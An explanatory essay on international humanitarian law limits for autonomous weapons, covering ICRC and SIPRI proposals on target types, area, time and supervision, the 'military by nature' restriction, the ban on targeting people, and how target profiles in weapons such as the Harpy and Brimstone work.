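# Limits on what, where, when and how much an autonomous weapon may attack

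## What autonomous weapons are and which limits have been proposed

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Activation is the last human act needed before the weapon can engage targets by itself, and an engagement is one use of force by the weapon against one target. Armed forces have used such weapons for years. Guns on warships fire by themselves at incoming missiles, and the protection systems on some tanks do the same against rockets. Loitering munitions are uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that wait over an area and dive onto a target, and some can attack radars without a separate order for each attack. A land mine, which explodes when a person or vehicle touches it or comes near, is a crude autonomous weapon.

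The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular target. That person can still set limits beforehand on the kinds of target, the area, the time, the number of engagements and the setting. Together these are the weapon's engagement limits.

The definition depends on two functions, selecting a target and applying force to it, regardless of the technology behind them, so a weapon can be autonomous without any artificial intelligence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a long-standing role in developing the law of war, tests for autonomy by asking whether a person chooses the specific target (ICRC 2021). Software that navigates a drone, or that keeps a missile locked onto a target a person has picked, therefore does not make the weapon autonomous in this sense. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International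 Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, also excludes software that only helps people decide what to attack.

The line between remote-controlled and autonomous weapons is less clear when a machine proposes a target and a person approves it. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) count such a system as remote-controlled only if the person really deliberates about the target. Otherwise, they regard it as in effect an autonomous weapon.

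### What the person who activates the weapon does not know

Suppose a commander wants to disable the enemy's air-defence radars before an air raid. If she knows where one radar is, she can fire a guided missile at it. She has then chosen what to attack, where and, to within minutes, when, though she may be wrong about any of these.

Now suppose she knows only that several mobile radars are operating somewhere in a valley. She launches a loitering munition with a target profile, the sensor pattern that the weapon treats as a sign that a target is present. Here the pattern is the radio emission of that type of radar. She knows what kind of object the weapon should hit, where it may search and how long it can stay in the air, but not which radar it will hit or whether it will find one. It may strike after five minutes or after fifty, at either end of the valley, so she cannot know what will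 be next to the radar when the warhead explodes.

Boulanin and colleagues describe a distance in time, space and understanding between a human decision to use force and its consequences. The gap in time is tiny for a ship's gun that fires at missiles, but it could be weeks or months for other weapons.

According to the ICRC, supporters of autonomous weapons say that they react faster, can close off an area without soldiers posted there, can keep attacking when the enemy jams radio links, and need few operators even in large numbers. Some also claim that machines will comply with the law better than soldiers do. The ICRC rejects that comparison because people carry the legal duties whatever weapon they use. It would instead compare a person using a weapon against a target they chose with a person using one against a target they did not choose. This seems right as a point about responsibility.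 The ICRC also claims that autonomy makes compliance harder, but it supports this with an argument about how the weapons work, not with casualty figures. The claim is harder to sustain for defence against incoming missiles, because the targets are unmistakably military and a crew may have no time to choose among them.

### The duties in attack

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs the conduct of armed conflict and protects people who are not fighting. The three IHL duties that matter most for autonomous weapons appear in Protocol I of 1977, an addition to the Geneva Conventions, and the ICRC also considers them customary law. They bind the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack.

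Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only against combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Under Article 52(2) of the Protocol, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Much of the difficulty with autonomous weapons comes from that last condition, since an object can meet the definition in the morning and not in the afternoon. The duty also rules out indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with a weapon that the user cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires.

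Proportionality concerns incidental harm to civilians from an attack on a lawful target. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. An attack is judged by what the attacker could foresee.

Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. According to the ICRC, if a commander could feasibly reduce civilian harm by using a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, this duty may rule out using an autonomous weapon instead.

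These rules apply to "attacks", which Article 49(1) defines as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. They therefore cover a gun that protects a ship as well as a munition sent over enemy territory. It is harder to say when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. On one reading, it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues hold that it begins at activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in direct danger, even if no sensor has detected it yet. They draw an analogy with mines. In a 1982 survey by the International Society of Military Law and the Law of War, the general feeling among members was that an attack exists whenever a laid mine directly endangers a person.

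The ICRC also holds that the attack starts at activation. It reasons that people must make the legal assessments and, by definition, no person takes part in selecting the target after activation, so the assessments have to come before it. This is persuasive, because if the attack began only at detection, the legal questions would arise when there might be nobody to answer them.

The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack, so the commander in the valley cannot offset a bad engagement with a good one. When she activates the weapon, she must be satisfied that every engagement that could occur would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. She must also allow for changes she could reasonably foresee. The ICRC gives some leeway for related engagements. For example, if several munitions seek out radars as part of one assault on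 an air-defence system, she may assess the military advantage of each in light of the whole assault.

### Three kinds of control

The SIPRI and ICRC project examined how anyone could meet that demand. It brought experts to Stockholm for two days in June 2019, and Boulanin and colleagues published the results a year later. They trace the difficulty to three sources. One is that the law requires value judgements while the weapon works with measurements, and no formula converts expected civilian deaths and anticipated military advantage into the same unit. Another is that circumstances change between programming and activation, and again between activation and engagement. For example, a house that soldiers have been using may stop being a military objective when they leave.

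The remaining source is unpredictability. Even a weapon that follows fixed rules such as "if x happens, do y" is hard to predict, because the consequences of y depend on where and when x happens. Machine learning can also make the weapon's own behavior less predictable, since its makers may be unable to explain why it classifies one object as a target and not another. A weapon that kept learning after activation would be even harder to predict.

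The experts at the workshop disagreed about what these difficulties mean. Some thought that better technology could overcome them, so that a more sophisticated weapon would need less control from its user. Boulanin and colleagues cite the legal scholars Schmitt and Thurnher as an example of this view. Others thought the difficulties indicated how much autonomy the law permits, however good the machine. In their view, people should make the judgements, and strict controls allow them to do so. Boulanin and colleagues cite a 2017 briefing by Maya Brehm for this position. Limits could loosen as machines improve on the first view, but are permanent on the second.

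In practice both camps accepted that a user should have three kinds of control, at a minimum.

Control over the weapon's parameters covers the type of target and the target profile, the search area, the operating time (how long after activation the weapon may engage), the warhead's effects, and fail-safe features such as automatic shutdown if the weapon leaves its area. Control over the environment means using the weapon where there are no civilians, or keeping them out with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings. Control through human–machine interaction lets a person watch the weapon at work, veto an engagement or switch the weapon off.

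All three kinds of limit are meant to offset unpredictability. In the valley, a narrow target profile means fewer things could set the weapon off, and a short operating period leaves less time for the situation to change. If the valley is a closed military zone, bystanders are unlikely. A working radio link would let the commander call the munition back. Overall, Boulanin and colleagues require that the user be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the place where she uses it, and that she exercise judgement and intent in using force there.

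The three kinds of control can partly substitute for one another. Where an enemy can jam the radio link, supervision becomes unreliable and control has to depend more on the limits set before launch. People are also bad at supervising a machine that usually works. Supervision still complements engagement limits, and Boulanin and colleagues expect most situations to need all three kinds of control.

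The support for this framework comes from expert reasoning, existing military practice and an exercise in which workshop participants varied fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. Nobody measured how much a given limit reduces error. The participants concluded that no single combination of limits suits every situation, and the result is a list of variables to weigh, without a maximum duration or area.

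### The ICRC's 2021 position

The ICRC had been urging states to agree limits since 2015, but had left open whether these should be law, policy or shared good practice. On 12 May 2021 it recommended new legally binding rules, with two prohibitions, and restrictions on every autonomous weapon not prohibited.

One proposed prohibition would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A user who cannot anticipate what will trigger a weapon cannot direct it or limit its effects, which the ICRC likens to firing blind. Engagement limits do not solve this problem, because even if a small, empty search area limits the damage, the user must still be able to direct the weapon at a specific military objective.

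The other prohibition would cover autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people. The legal argument is that a soldier who surrenders or falls wounded becomes protected within seconds, so even a very short operating time can be too long. People also surrender and react to wounds in too many ways for a target profile to capture. The ICRC adds an ethical argument, that such a weapon reduces a human life to sensor data, and cites the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines as a precedent.

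The ICRC proposed four kinds of restriction for the remaining weapons, to be used in combination. Each should make it easier, in a different way, for a person to judge a specific attack.

An autonomous weapon can be limited to certain types of target, for instance military objectives by nature (objects whose inherent character is military, such as warships). This limit helps because a commander's legal judgement about such objects, if sound at nine o'clock, will very probably still be sound at ten, when the weapon finds one.

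Limits on duration, geographical area and scale reduce the number of possible engagements that an autonomous weapon's user has to judge in advance. Each additional hour or square kilometre brings more objects that might trigger the weapon and more chances for the surroundings to change. If the area is small and the time short, the user can know the situation well enough to foresee the effects. A cap on the number of engagements limits the harm if the user is wrong.

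Some limits restrict where autonomous weapons may be used, for instance to places without civilians or civilian objects. These limits address two dangers. A weapon may attack a civilian car that matches a profile meant for a military jeep, or it may attack an actual military jeep and harm civilians nearby. In such places, proportionality is much easier to assess, and distinction between military and civilian targets depends less on the sensor.

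Requiring human supervision, with the means to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time, lets people fulfil their duty to cancel or suspend an attack that has gone wrong. In its later paper, the ICRC adds that a weapon without such means must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

Even with these measures, the commander still does not know which radar the munition will hit. The measures narrow the possible engagements until, ideally, the same legal judgment applies to all of them. She can then judge this small class in advance, and not knowing the particular target no longer matters legally. This appears sufficient for her legal duties as long as the class really is uniform, which is a demanding condition. Some people will still object on ethical grounds. Boulanin and colleagues point out that a strict view, which requires a person to reason about every use of force, would rule out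 almost all autonomous weapons, perhaps with an exception for use against uninhabited military targets such as missiles.

In 2021, the ICRC suggested limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature" and to settings without civilians, but only as examples of suitable limits. In the later paper, it recommends both as treaty restrictions. It argues that they reflect what armed forces mostly do already, but warns that armed forces are starting to use these weapons against more kinds of target and in more kinds of place.

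### Binding limits or existing law

The campaign groups Stop Killer Robots and Article 36 welcomed the ICRC's call for a treaty, in *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems* and *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* respectively. Many states had already asked for binding rules by then, while others, as the ICRC acknowledged in 2021, considered national measures sufficient. The argument for relying on existing law is that it binds the users of any weapon, and that Article 36 of Protocol I already requires its parties to review the legality of each new weapon. The ICRC accepts much of this and thinks a rigorous review should lead to many of the limits it proposes. But it argues that states interpret the existing rules differently, so a common text would bring clarity that separate national reviews cannot.

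Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's expert group adopted elements of a possible instrument in September 2026, ahead of a decision by the member states due in November. The ICRC has said that most of those states are ready to renounce autonomous weapons that pose unacceptable risks and to limit all others, but a state can be ready to accept limits without wanting a treaty. Agreement on the form of the limits would not settle their content either. One expert who spoke to Defense One (2021) expected that, if states took up the ICRC's recommendations, they would then argue about the meaning of the terms, starting with what counts as an "unpredictable" weapon.

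## Choosing which kinds of object may be attacked

The commander in the valley set her first limit when she decided that the munition should attack only radars. In doing so, she made a legal judgement about a whole class of objects before she knew which of them the weapon would find. She had to apply the definition of a military objective in Article 52(2) of Protocol I.

### The test for a military objective

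Under Article 52(2), an object may be attacked only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. The contribution can come from the object's nature, location, use or purpose. A tank contributes through its nature because it is built for fighting. A hill can contribute through its location, for example if soldiers on top can see the road below. A hotel contributes through its use while troops are sleeping there. Purpose means intended future use, so a bridge contributes through its purpose when enemy forces are about to cross it.

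Any object that fails either condition is a civilian object. When in doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, an attacker must presume that it is civilian.

Use can change within minutes, often without any outward sign. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle requisitioned by an army to take soldiers to the front line. During the journey it is a military objective. Once the soldiers have got out and the owner is driving home, it is a civilian vehicle again, with the same shape, heat and speed as before. A person who watched the soldiers leave could know this, but a weapon that arrives later detects only a vehicle. Purpose is even harder to judge, because it depends on what the enemy intends. Staff officers can sometimes infer that from intercepted orders or from units moving towards a river. The ICRC argues that such clues are too varied and too dependent on context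 to include in a generalised target profile.

Objects that are military by nature seem to avoid the problem of an object's status changing before the attack. A lawyer can decide months before a war that warships are military objects, and nobody expects the answer to be different when a weapon encounters one.

### The ICRC's argument for "military by nature"

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the group's final session, proposes a single clause restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC generally counts enemy weapons, military radars, tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships among these. According to the ICRC, earlier drafts of the group's text contained the restriction (though by December 2025 the wording was only "military objects"), and its removal significantly undermined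 the text.

The main argument for limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as warships, is that their legal status is stable, so a judgement made at activation will probably still hold when the weapon strikes. All other military objectives are civilian objects that have become targets for a time, and they can change back. In the working paper, the ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries military personnel and then returns to purely civilian service before the weapon strikes it.

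This reasoning is sound, but it supports only a comparison between kinds of target. The ICRC says that the contribution of a tank or a warship is less variable than that of a requisitioned bus, and that the risk of hitting a civilian object is lower. It also says that armed forces may not classify objects in sweeping or anticipatory ways, and that objects that are military by nature are exempt from this rule only "to some extent". This is a strong reason to prefer such targets, but a treaty ban on all others is justified only if the remaining risk with them is too high to accept, whatever other limits the user sets.

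The ICRC adds that weapons can more easily tell objects of this kind apart from civilian ones. A weapon that reacts to the sonar signature, shape and heading of a type of submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. A weapon meant to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over may well strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. This contrast is convincing at sea but weaker on land, because some military vehicles resemble civilian ones to a sensor. In an example from the ICRC's own paper, a user sends an autonomous weapon against a type of troop carrier in an area where she could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. The attack is indiscriminate, even though a troop carrier is military by nature. How easily a weapon can tell a type of target apart therefore depends on the target profile and the surroundings as well as on the type.

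In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026), a professor of international law at Exeter, agrees with the ICRC that the restriction matches existing practice, though he disagrees with it on other points. His best-known example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the United States Navy in 1980 and that more than twenty other states have since adopted. He notes that armed forces have so far used such systems mainly against missiles and military aircraft, where there are few civilians. Mines are the large exception, and the ICRC acknowledges that armed forces have used them with far fewer restrictions.

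Practice is also changing, as both the ICRC and Sari expect. Asia Times, relaying a New York Times report, describes a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 that killed three civilians. The drone's operators had programmed it to fly to the station, and on the approach an AI system chose the exact target, probably propane tanks. Since people had chosen the station, the attack is a borderline case under the ICRC's definition of autonomy. But a petrol station is not military by nature, and it could be a lawful target only because of what it was supplying or was about to supply. The ICRC does not want this kind of judgement left to autonomous weapons. If more such attacks follow, states will find the restriction harder to accept, which is why the ICRC wants them to agree on it early.

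### Does "by nature" settle the matter?

Suppose states adopted the restriction, and the commander's munition attacks only a military type of radar. It is disputed whether she must do anything more to comply with the rule of distinction.

Sari argues that knowing a kind of object is military does not satisfy the duty in Article 57 to verify targets. The duty refers to "the objectives to be attacked", which he reads as the particular object the weapon is about to hit. A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are military by nature without knowing whether the object the sensor has just detected is a rocket launcher or a lorry. He finds the same focus on the individual object in the drafting history, in the military manuals of Denmark, Norway and the United States, and in the case law. In a case about the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the judges asked whether credible intelligence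 supported treating the specific target as military, and found none. In another case, appeal judges refused to decide whether attacks were lawful based on the character of the zones in which they took place.

These cases concerned people accused of attacking civilians, so they are not closely analogous to a sensor that picks out radars. They do support the general point that labelling an area or a class cannot replace a judgement about the target. The jurist Frits Kalshoven, whom Sari cites, similarly argued from Article 52(2) that commanders may not rely exclusively on abstract categories, because an object must meet the definition in the circumstances at the time.

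Someone who trusts categories more could answer that an enemy tank in a continuing war practically always meets both conditions, since a tank that is idle today can fight tomorrow. A trace of this view appears in the ICRC's draft rules of 1958, whose commentary suggested that planners should ensure that a target belongs to a category of "generally recognised military importance". But the draft also required attackers to make sure that the particular objective was duly identified, so even then belonging to a category was not enough.

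Kalshoven's reading seems right, because Article 52(2) contains no exception for any class of object. An object may contribute to military action by its nature, but the attacker must still find a definite advantage in attacking it. The advantage of destroying a working enemy radar is rarely in doubt during heavy fighting, but it is more doubtful when a ceasefire is close or the front has moved on.

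Proportionality also depends on the size of the military advantage. Destroying a radar before an air raid may open the way for the aircraft, while destroying an identical one afterwards may achieve very little and endanger the people living nearby just as much. The ICRC accepts that the advantage of destroying identical objects varies with the wider military situation. A user who relies on objects being military objectives "by nature" must therefore also be confident that every strike during the operating time will bring enough advantage to justify the expected civilian harm.

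The ICRC and Sari agree that every strike must be lawful, but disagree about when the user can check that it is. The ICRC requires the user to do all the checking at activation. Sari holds that nobody can complete verification then, because the object is still unknown. He divides the duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding on legal status, and establishing which individual object is meant. He then asks how operators and machines share them. For example, a person could decide beforehand that rocket launchers are military objectives, and the weapon's sensors would supply the evidence that a particular object is a rocket launcher. The drawback of Sari's reading is that part of the duty depends on the machine after activation, while the drawback of the ICRC's is that the user has to answer for objects nobody has looked at.

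Choosing a class of objects is different from choosing a target. Under the agreed definition, as explained in a United Nations transcript of the expert group's September 2026 session, a system still counts as autonomous if people set a category of targets and the system determines which objects in it to engage.

### Where nature and lawfulness come apart

A tank on display outside a museum contributes nothing to military action, and destroying it would bring no military advantage, so it is not a military objective. A lawyer might instead say that it has lost its military nature and become a monument. Either way, a weapon that recognises tanks by their outline could attack it. To prevent this, the user would have to make the weapon also require another sign, such as engine heat or movement, or exclude the town from the search area.

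Whether an abandoned tank may be attacked is less clear. If the enemy can tow it away and repair it, destroying it offers a military advantage. Destroying a burned-out tank offers none, and the only people near it may be villagers stripping it for metal. A human observer would probably want to know how long the tank has been there and who can reach it, which are not part of its nature.

Captured vehicles raise a different problem, because an object can be military by nature without belonging to the enemy. If the commander's own troops capture an enemy tank and drive it, a weapon that looks for that model will attack them. Both sides may also have bought the same model. The rules of IHL on distinction are of little use to her here, since they exist mainly to protect civilians. She would have to rely on keeping her own forces out of the search area.

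A tank whose crew is surrendering is perhaps the most troubling case. The tank remains a military object, but attackers may not target the crew once they clearly express an intention to surrender. The ICRC observes that there is no single agreed way of surrendering. States even disagree about the white flag, which France and Belgium regard as a sign of surrender and the United States and Canada as a wish to negotiate. A target profile for a tank contains nothing about surrender. Restricting targets to military objects by nature does not prevent the strike, and neither would a ban on targeting people, because the weapon is reacting to the vehicle. To prevent it, someone would have to be watching and able to call it off. If nobody can, the commander has to consider before activation whether surrender is a realistic prospect there and then. It may not be for an advancing unit, but it is for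 one that has been surrounded for a week.

Whether the restriction protects a radar that serves both an air force and civil aviation depends on whether the radar is military by nature. A civilian air traffic radar that also feeds data to the military is a target only through its use, so the restriction would bar an autonomous weapon from attacking it. A radar that the armed forces own and airliners also rely on is arguably military by nature. The restriction then allows the attack, but the attacker must weigh the harm to civil aviation when assessing proportionality. The ICRC says that attackers must count indirect harm they could reasonably foresee, with no fixed limit of time or distance. That would include harm to an airliner that loses its guidance. The munition detects the same emissions whichever flights the radar is handling, so the commander has to find out before launch which radars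 of that type airliners depend on.

The restriction also forbids some attacks that may be lawful. A pickup carrying soldiers and a bridge that an enemy column is crossing are both military objectives through their use, for as long as that use lasts. The restriction matters little for the bridge, because it stays in place and a commander can find it on a map and attack it with an ordinary guided weapon. If she instead sent an autonomous weapon to attack any bridge in a province, she would have to judge for each one whether the enemy was about to use it. The restriction matters more for the pickup, because it moves and she may not know where it is.

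### Armies that use civilian vehicles

The military objection to limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature is that much of what keeps an opponent fighting would be off limits. Armed forces move soldiers, ammunition and fuel in vans and lorries of the same models that civilians drive, and they fly small drones that anyone can buy. These vehicles and drones are lawful targets while the enemy is using them. The restriction would also affect forces unevenly, since an army with purpose-built armour would be exposed to autonomous attack and a militia in pickups would largely escape it. An army might put its troops into civilian vehicles to avoid autonomous attack, which would endanger civilians who drive the same models.

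Supporters of the restriction can reply that every lawful target remains lawful. The commander may still attack the pickup with a weapon that she or an operator aims at it, after someone has seen the soldiers climb in. She just can't leave the choice among pickups to a sensor. The restriction also rules out sensor-selected attacks on the kinds of object for which a target profile is worst at separating soldiers from civilians, as with the utility trucks.

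This is a good answer wherever somebody can watch the pickup and guide a weapon to it. That may be impossible when the enemy is jamming radio links, and jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting autonomous weapons. In those conditions the restriction reduces military capability. The case for it then depends on how much civilian harm it prevents, for which the ICRC gives examples and reasoning rather than figures.

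The boundary of the category is also unclear. A pickup with a mounted machine gun is arguably military by nature while the gun is attached, because the gun is an enemy weapon, but a standard commercial lorry in army paint may not be. States that accepted the principle could still disagree about many vehicles.

A treaty might meet part of the objection with a looser rule, allowing autonomous attacks whenever the user had good grounds to expect a target's legal status to stay the same until the strike. The ICRC is concerned with whether that status will hold, which depends on the operating time as well as the type of target. If scouts report that the enemy has closed a road and filled it with requisitioned lorries, the lorries' status will probably hold for the next five minutes. Under this rule, though, each commander would judge her own grounds, often in a hurry, and outsiders would find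 it hard to check her. A limit on target types is cruder, but a weapons reviewer can apply much of it before the weapon reaches any commander. Although the cruder rule forbids some attacks that would have been lawful, it looks preferable because states need to be able to hold each other to the treaty.

### People as targets

The August 2026 working paper also gives wording for the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. The clause would prohibit developing or using an autonomous weapon that is triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The first part repeats language from the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines. The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), contained no such ban. It prohibited making civilians the object of attack, which leaves soldiers as possible targets.

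The ICRC makes the legal argument that a soldier can surrender or fall wounded within seconds. It adds that a soldier laying down his rifle and raising his hands may produce much the same sensor data as one bringing a rifle to his shoulder.

Civilians pose a further difficulty because they lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the hostilities, and whether they are doing so can depend on their reasons. The ICRC describes a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he means to sell them for his own gain, but soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is stealing them for the enemy, even though the act looks the same in both cases. An attacker who is in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian, and no one has a way to turn that assessment into numbers for a target profile.

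An old rule also prohibits denial of quarter, which means conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC thinks that weapons that cannot recognise surrender or unconsciousness might breach this rule, depending on how armed forces use them. The danger is greatest with swarms, where one munition after another could strike soldiers who have already surrendered or been incapacitated.

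The working paper also covers uses outside the battlefield. Police forces might acquire such weapons, although human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might obtain or modify them. These are reasons to ban the weapon itself, since a rule about its use in war would not apply to most of these cases.

A separate ethical argument would apply even to a weapon that made no mistakes. The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (March 2024) states that killing people on the basis of a machine process undermines the agency of the person using force and the dignity of the person killed. It notes that states have already given people more protection than objects, by restricting blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and bullets that explode inside the body.

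If this argument is right, it seems to rule out more than the clause does. Sailors also die through a machine process when an autonomous weapon sinks their warship, yet the ICRC would still allow warships as targets. The ICRC can defend its line by precedent, since the 1997 treaty banned mines that people set off but not those meant for vehicles. Precedent is a respectable reason for a treaty, but it does not explain why the sailors' dignity counts for less.

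A more general objection to additions of this kind is that they do not appear in existing IHL. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, a campaign group's account of the March 2026 talks, reports that some delegations rejected certain concepts on this ground. They were mainly objecting to "human control", but the same reasoning applies to a ban on targeting people, because soldiers are lawful targets and the law already protects those who surrender, whatever weapon the attacker is using. The ICRC does not dispute that its two limits are additional to existing law. Pakistan replied in the same talks that safeguards should be judged by whether they meet the challenges of this century, not by whether the words are already in the law. This is a fair answer to an objection about wording, but it leaves open whether existing law would be enough if everyone obeyed it.

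That question depends on whether there is anywhere a user could lawfully let an autonomous weapon fire at people. The ICRC says only that it is "difficult to envisage" realistic combat situations in which this would not carry a significant risk of violations. The best candidate is probably a fenced strip of ground between two armies that no civilian can enter, where a target profile for people would not need to separate civilians from soldiers. But the sensor could not distinguish a soldier crossing the strip to surrender from anyone else crossing it. A supervisor watching every approach could hold fire for him, though she would then be close to choosing each target herself.

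## Checking what the sensor will accept as a target

The commander limited her munition to radars, but the munition only compares the signals from its sensor with a stored pattern, the target profile, and attacks the source of any match. Her limit therefore holds only to the extent that the profile matches radars and nothing else. Before activation, she needs to know where the profile and the category differ, and she depends on the people who tested the weapon to tell her.

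### How a type becomes a profile

*Target profiles* (2020), a discussion paper from the British campaign group Article 36, separates weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from weapons that apply force to a "what". An artillery crew fires at a place where someone has judged the target to be, so the shell needs no description of the target. A mine needs a description because nobody knows when something will come along or what it will be. This description is the target profile, and in existing weapons it may be a weight, the heat shape of an engine, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of a missile.

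Mines are a simple example of a mismatch between the intended target and what the sensor accepts. Designers intend anti-personnel mines for enemy soldiers, but a common design explodes under any weight above 10 kilograms, which includes children, livestock and cars. An anti-vehicle mine may need more than 150 kilograms, a weight that fewer things reach. In practice, the two types differ largely in this threshold and in the amount of explosive. States have already argued about the threshold because they worried that sensitive fuzes would make an anti-vehicle mine's target profile too similar to an anti-personnel mine's. Rules about target profiles would therefore have a precedent.

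A target profile is "always only an approximation of intent", according to Article 36. A wide profile accepts objects outside the intended type, while a narrow one misses some objects of that type, such as a tank with its turret turned the wrong way. Designers can usually reduce one error only by increasing the other. For a weapon that hunts vehicles on land, the law gives a clear reason to prefer misses, since missing a tank loses some military advantage, while mistaking a bus for a target kills its passengers. The choice is harder for a weapon that defends a crew against incoming missiles, because missing a single missile may kill the crew.

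Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that reacts to the heat of vehicle engines. A commander might launch it against armoured vehicles in an area where civilians also drive. To judge the attack, she must know that civilian cars fit the weapon's target profile. She does not need to know the sensor values, but somebody must have tested the weapon on more than armoured vehicles, because a test on tanks alone only measures how often the weapon finds tanks and does not show what else it would attack.

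### Radar emissions and radar shapes

The munition in the commander's valley resembles the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries built to attack air-defence radars. Its target profile is a radio emission. Few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, so this profile can be quite selective, but one loose enough to accept radars in general would also accept those used for weather and air traffic control. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) explains that the munition breaks off its attack and resumes loitering if the radar stops transmitting. The Harpy carries no camera, so its data contain no information about what is beside the transmitter.

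There is good evidence that the Harpy can attack without a person approving each target. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes Harpy-class munitions among the weapons that can do so under defined conditions. Bode and Watts note that many analysts regard the Harpy as an autonomous weapon, but that it is unclear whether any armed force has used it that way.

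Brimstone, an anti-tank missile that the European company MBDA makes for combat aircraft, has a mode that recognises targets by their radar shape. According to a profile of the missile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the crew launches it towards vehicles beyond their line of sight. The missile then searches a "kill box", an area the crew set beforehand, with a very short-wavelength radar, and recognition software evaluates the images. The settings in a 2006 briefing published by the Precision Strike Association, an American defence-industry group, include the target position, the points where the search starts and stops, and self-destruction. In this mode a person approves the launch and the area, but nobody approves the particular vehicle.

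Other modes keep a person involved up to impact. MBDA's *Brimstone datasheet* (2025) lists laser guidance, combined laser and radar guidance for fast-moving targets, and a "fire-and-forget" mode for attacking several targets at once. MBDA, which sells the missile, claims "proven high confidence in mission success" for all three, but a reviewer would need to know how often the missile picks the wrong vehicle when it searches alone.

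Over Syria and Iraq, Britain's Royal Air Force used Brimstone's laser guidance instead of its autonomous mode because, according to UST Media, the rules of engagement required crews to identify the target visually and lock on before launch. Brimstone was designed for a Cold War front, where a crew could fire towards the enemy in any weather and trust the missile to find tanks. A vehicle's shape is much weaker evidence that it belongs to the enemy in a war without a front line, where friend, enemy and civilian share the roads. Whether a human approved Brimstone's targets thus depended on the rules its users adopted, and a reviewer could not tell from the hardware alone which mode they used.

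### Image recognition

A camera collects far more detail than a pressure plate or a radio receiver. Developers usually train the recognition software on large numbers of labelled pictures, and the resulting profile consists of the trained model's numerical settings rather than a written list of conditions. Article 36 warns that such software may mistake an object for a target even when a person would see no resemblance between them, which makes its false alarms hard to predict.

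Moyes (2019) would prohibit weapons with machine-learned target profiles if commanders do not know what actually triggers force. A developer could answer that commanders don't need to know why the software accepts an object if thorough testing has established which objects it accepts. That answer is reasonable for a weapon that meets only a few kinds of object, such as one used at sea, but much weaker for a weapon used over a town, where it may meet objects the testers did not think to try.

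To find out how far such software had spread, Bode and Watts, who study international security, catalogued 24 loitering munitions made by companies in ten states. Eight of the munitions are Israeli and four are American, and at least 16 states have acquired one or more of the 24. The catalogue is based on public sources: makers' brochures, defence ministry statements, press reports and social media posts. Bode and Watts deliberately included leading producers, newer ones and weapons that had been used in combat, along with a few that never entered service, so the proportions they found may not hold for loitering munitions in general.

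All 24 munitions appeared to have some automated navigation. Makers advertised most as needing a person to authorise each strike, and a majority as letting the operator call off an attack. At least eight had some software for recognising targets or objects, according to advertisements or other descriptions. Bode and Watts conclude that the munitions appear to have a latent ability to find and strike targets without further human intervention, although makers generally promise human approval.

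They also found that the intended targets had changed. The earliest loitering munitions were large and designed to attack radars. Since the early 2010s, companies have developed smaller ones for infantry and special forces. Of the 24 munitions on their list, three are meant mainly for radars, nine for armoured vehicles and twelve for soldiers and light vehicles. Fourteen can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people, and makers advertise several for use in cities. The change in targets matters for target profiles because soldiers and pickups, unlike radars, emit no distinctive signal.

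Bode and Watts acknowledge that public sources can prove little. Companies may exaggerate autonomy to customers and play it down before the United Nations, and a weapon's advertised abilities do not show how soldiers use it. Article 36 collaborated on the publication, and Bode and Watts call for a treaty. They believe that autonomy has already reduced the quality of human control over particular strikes. Their catalogue supports a weaker claim, that manufacturers widely offer the technology to attack without human approval.

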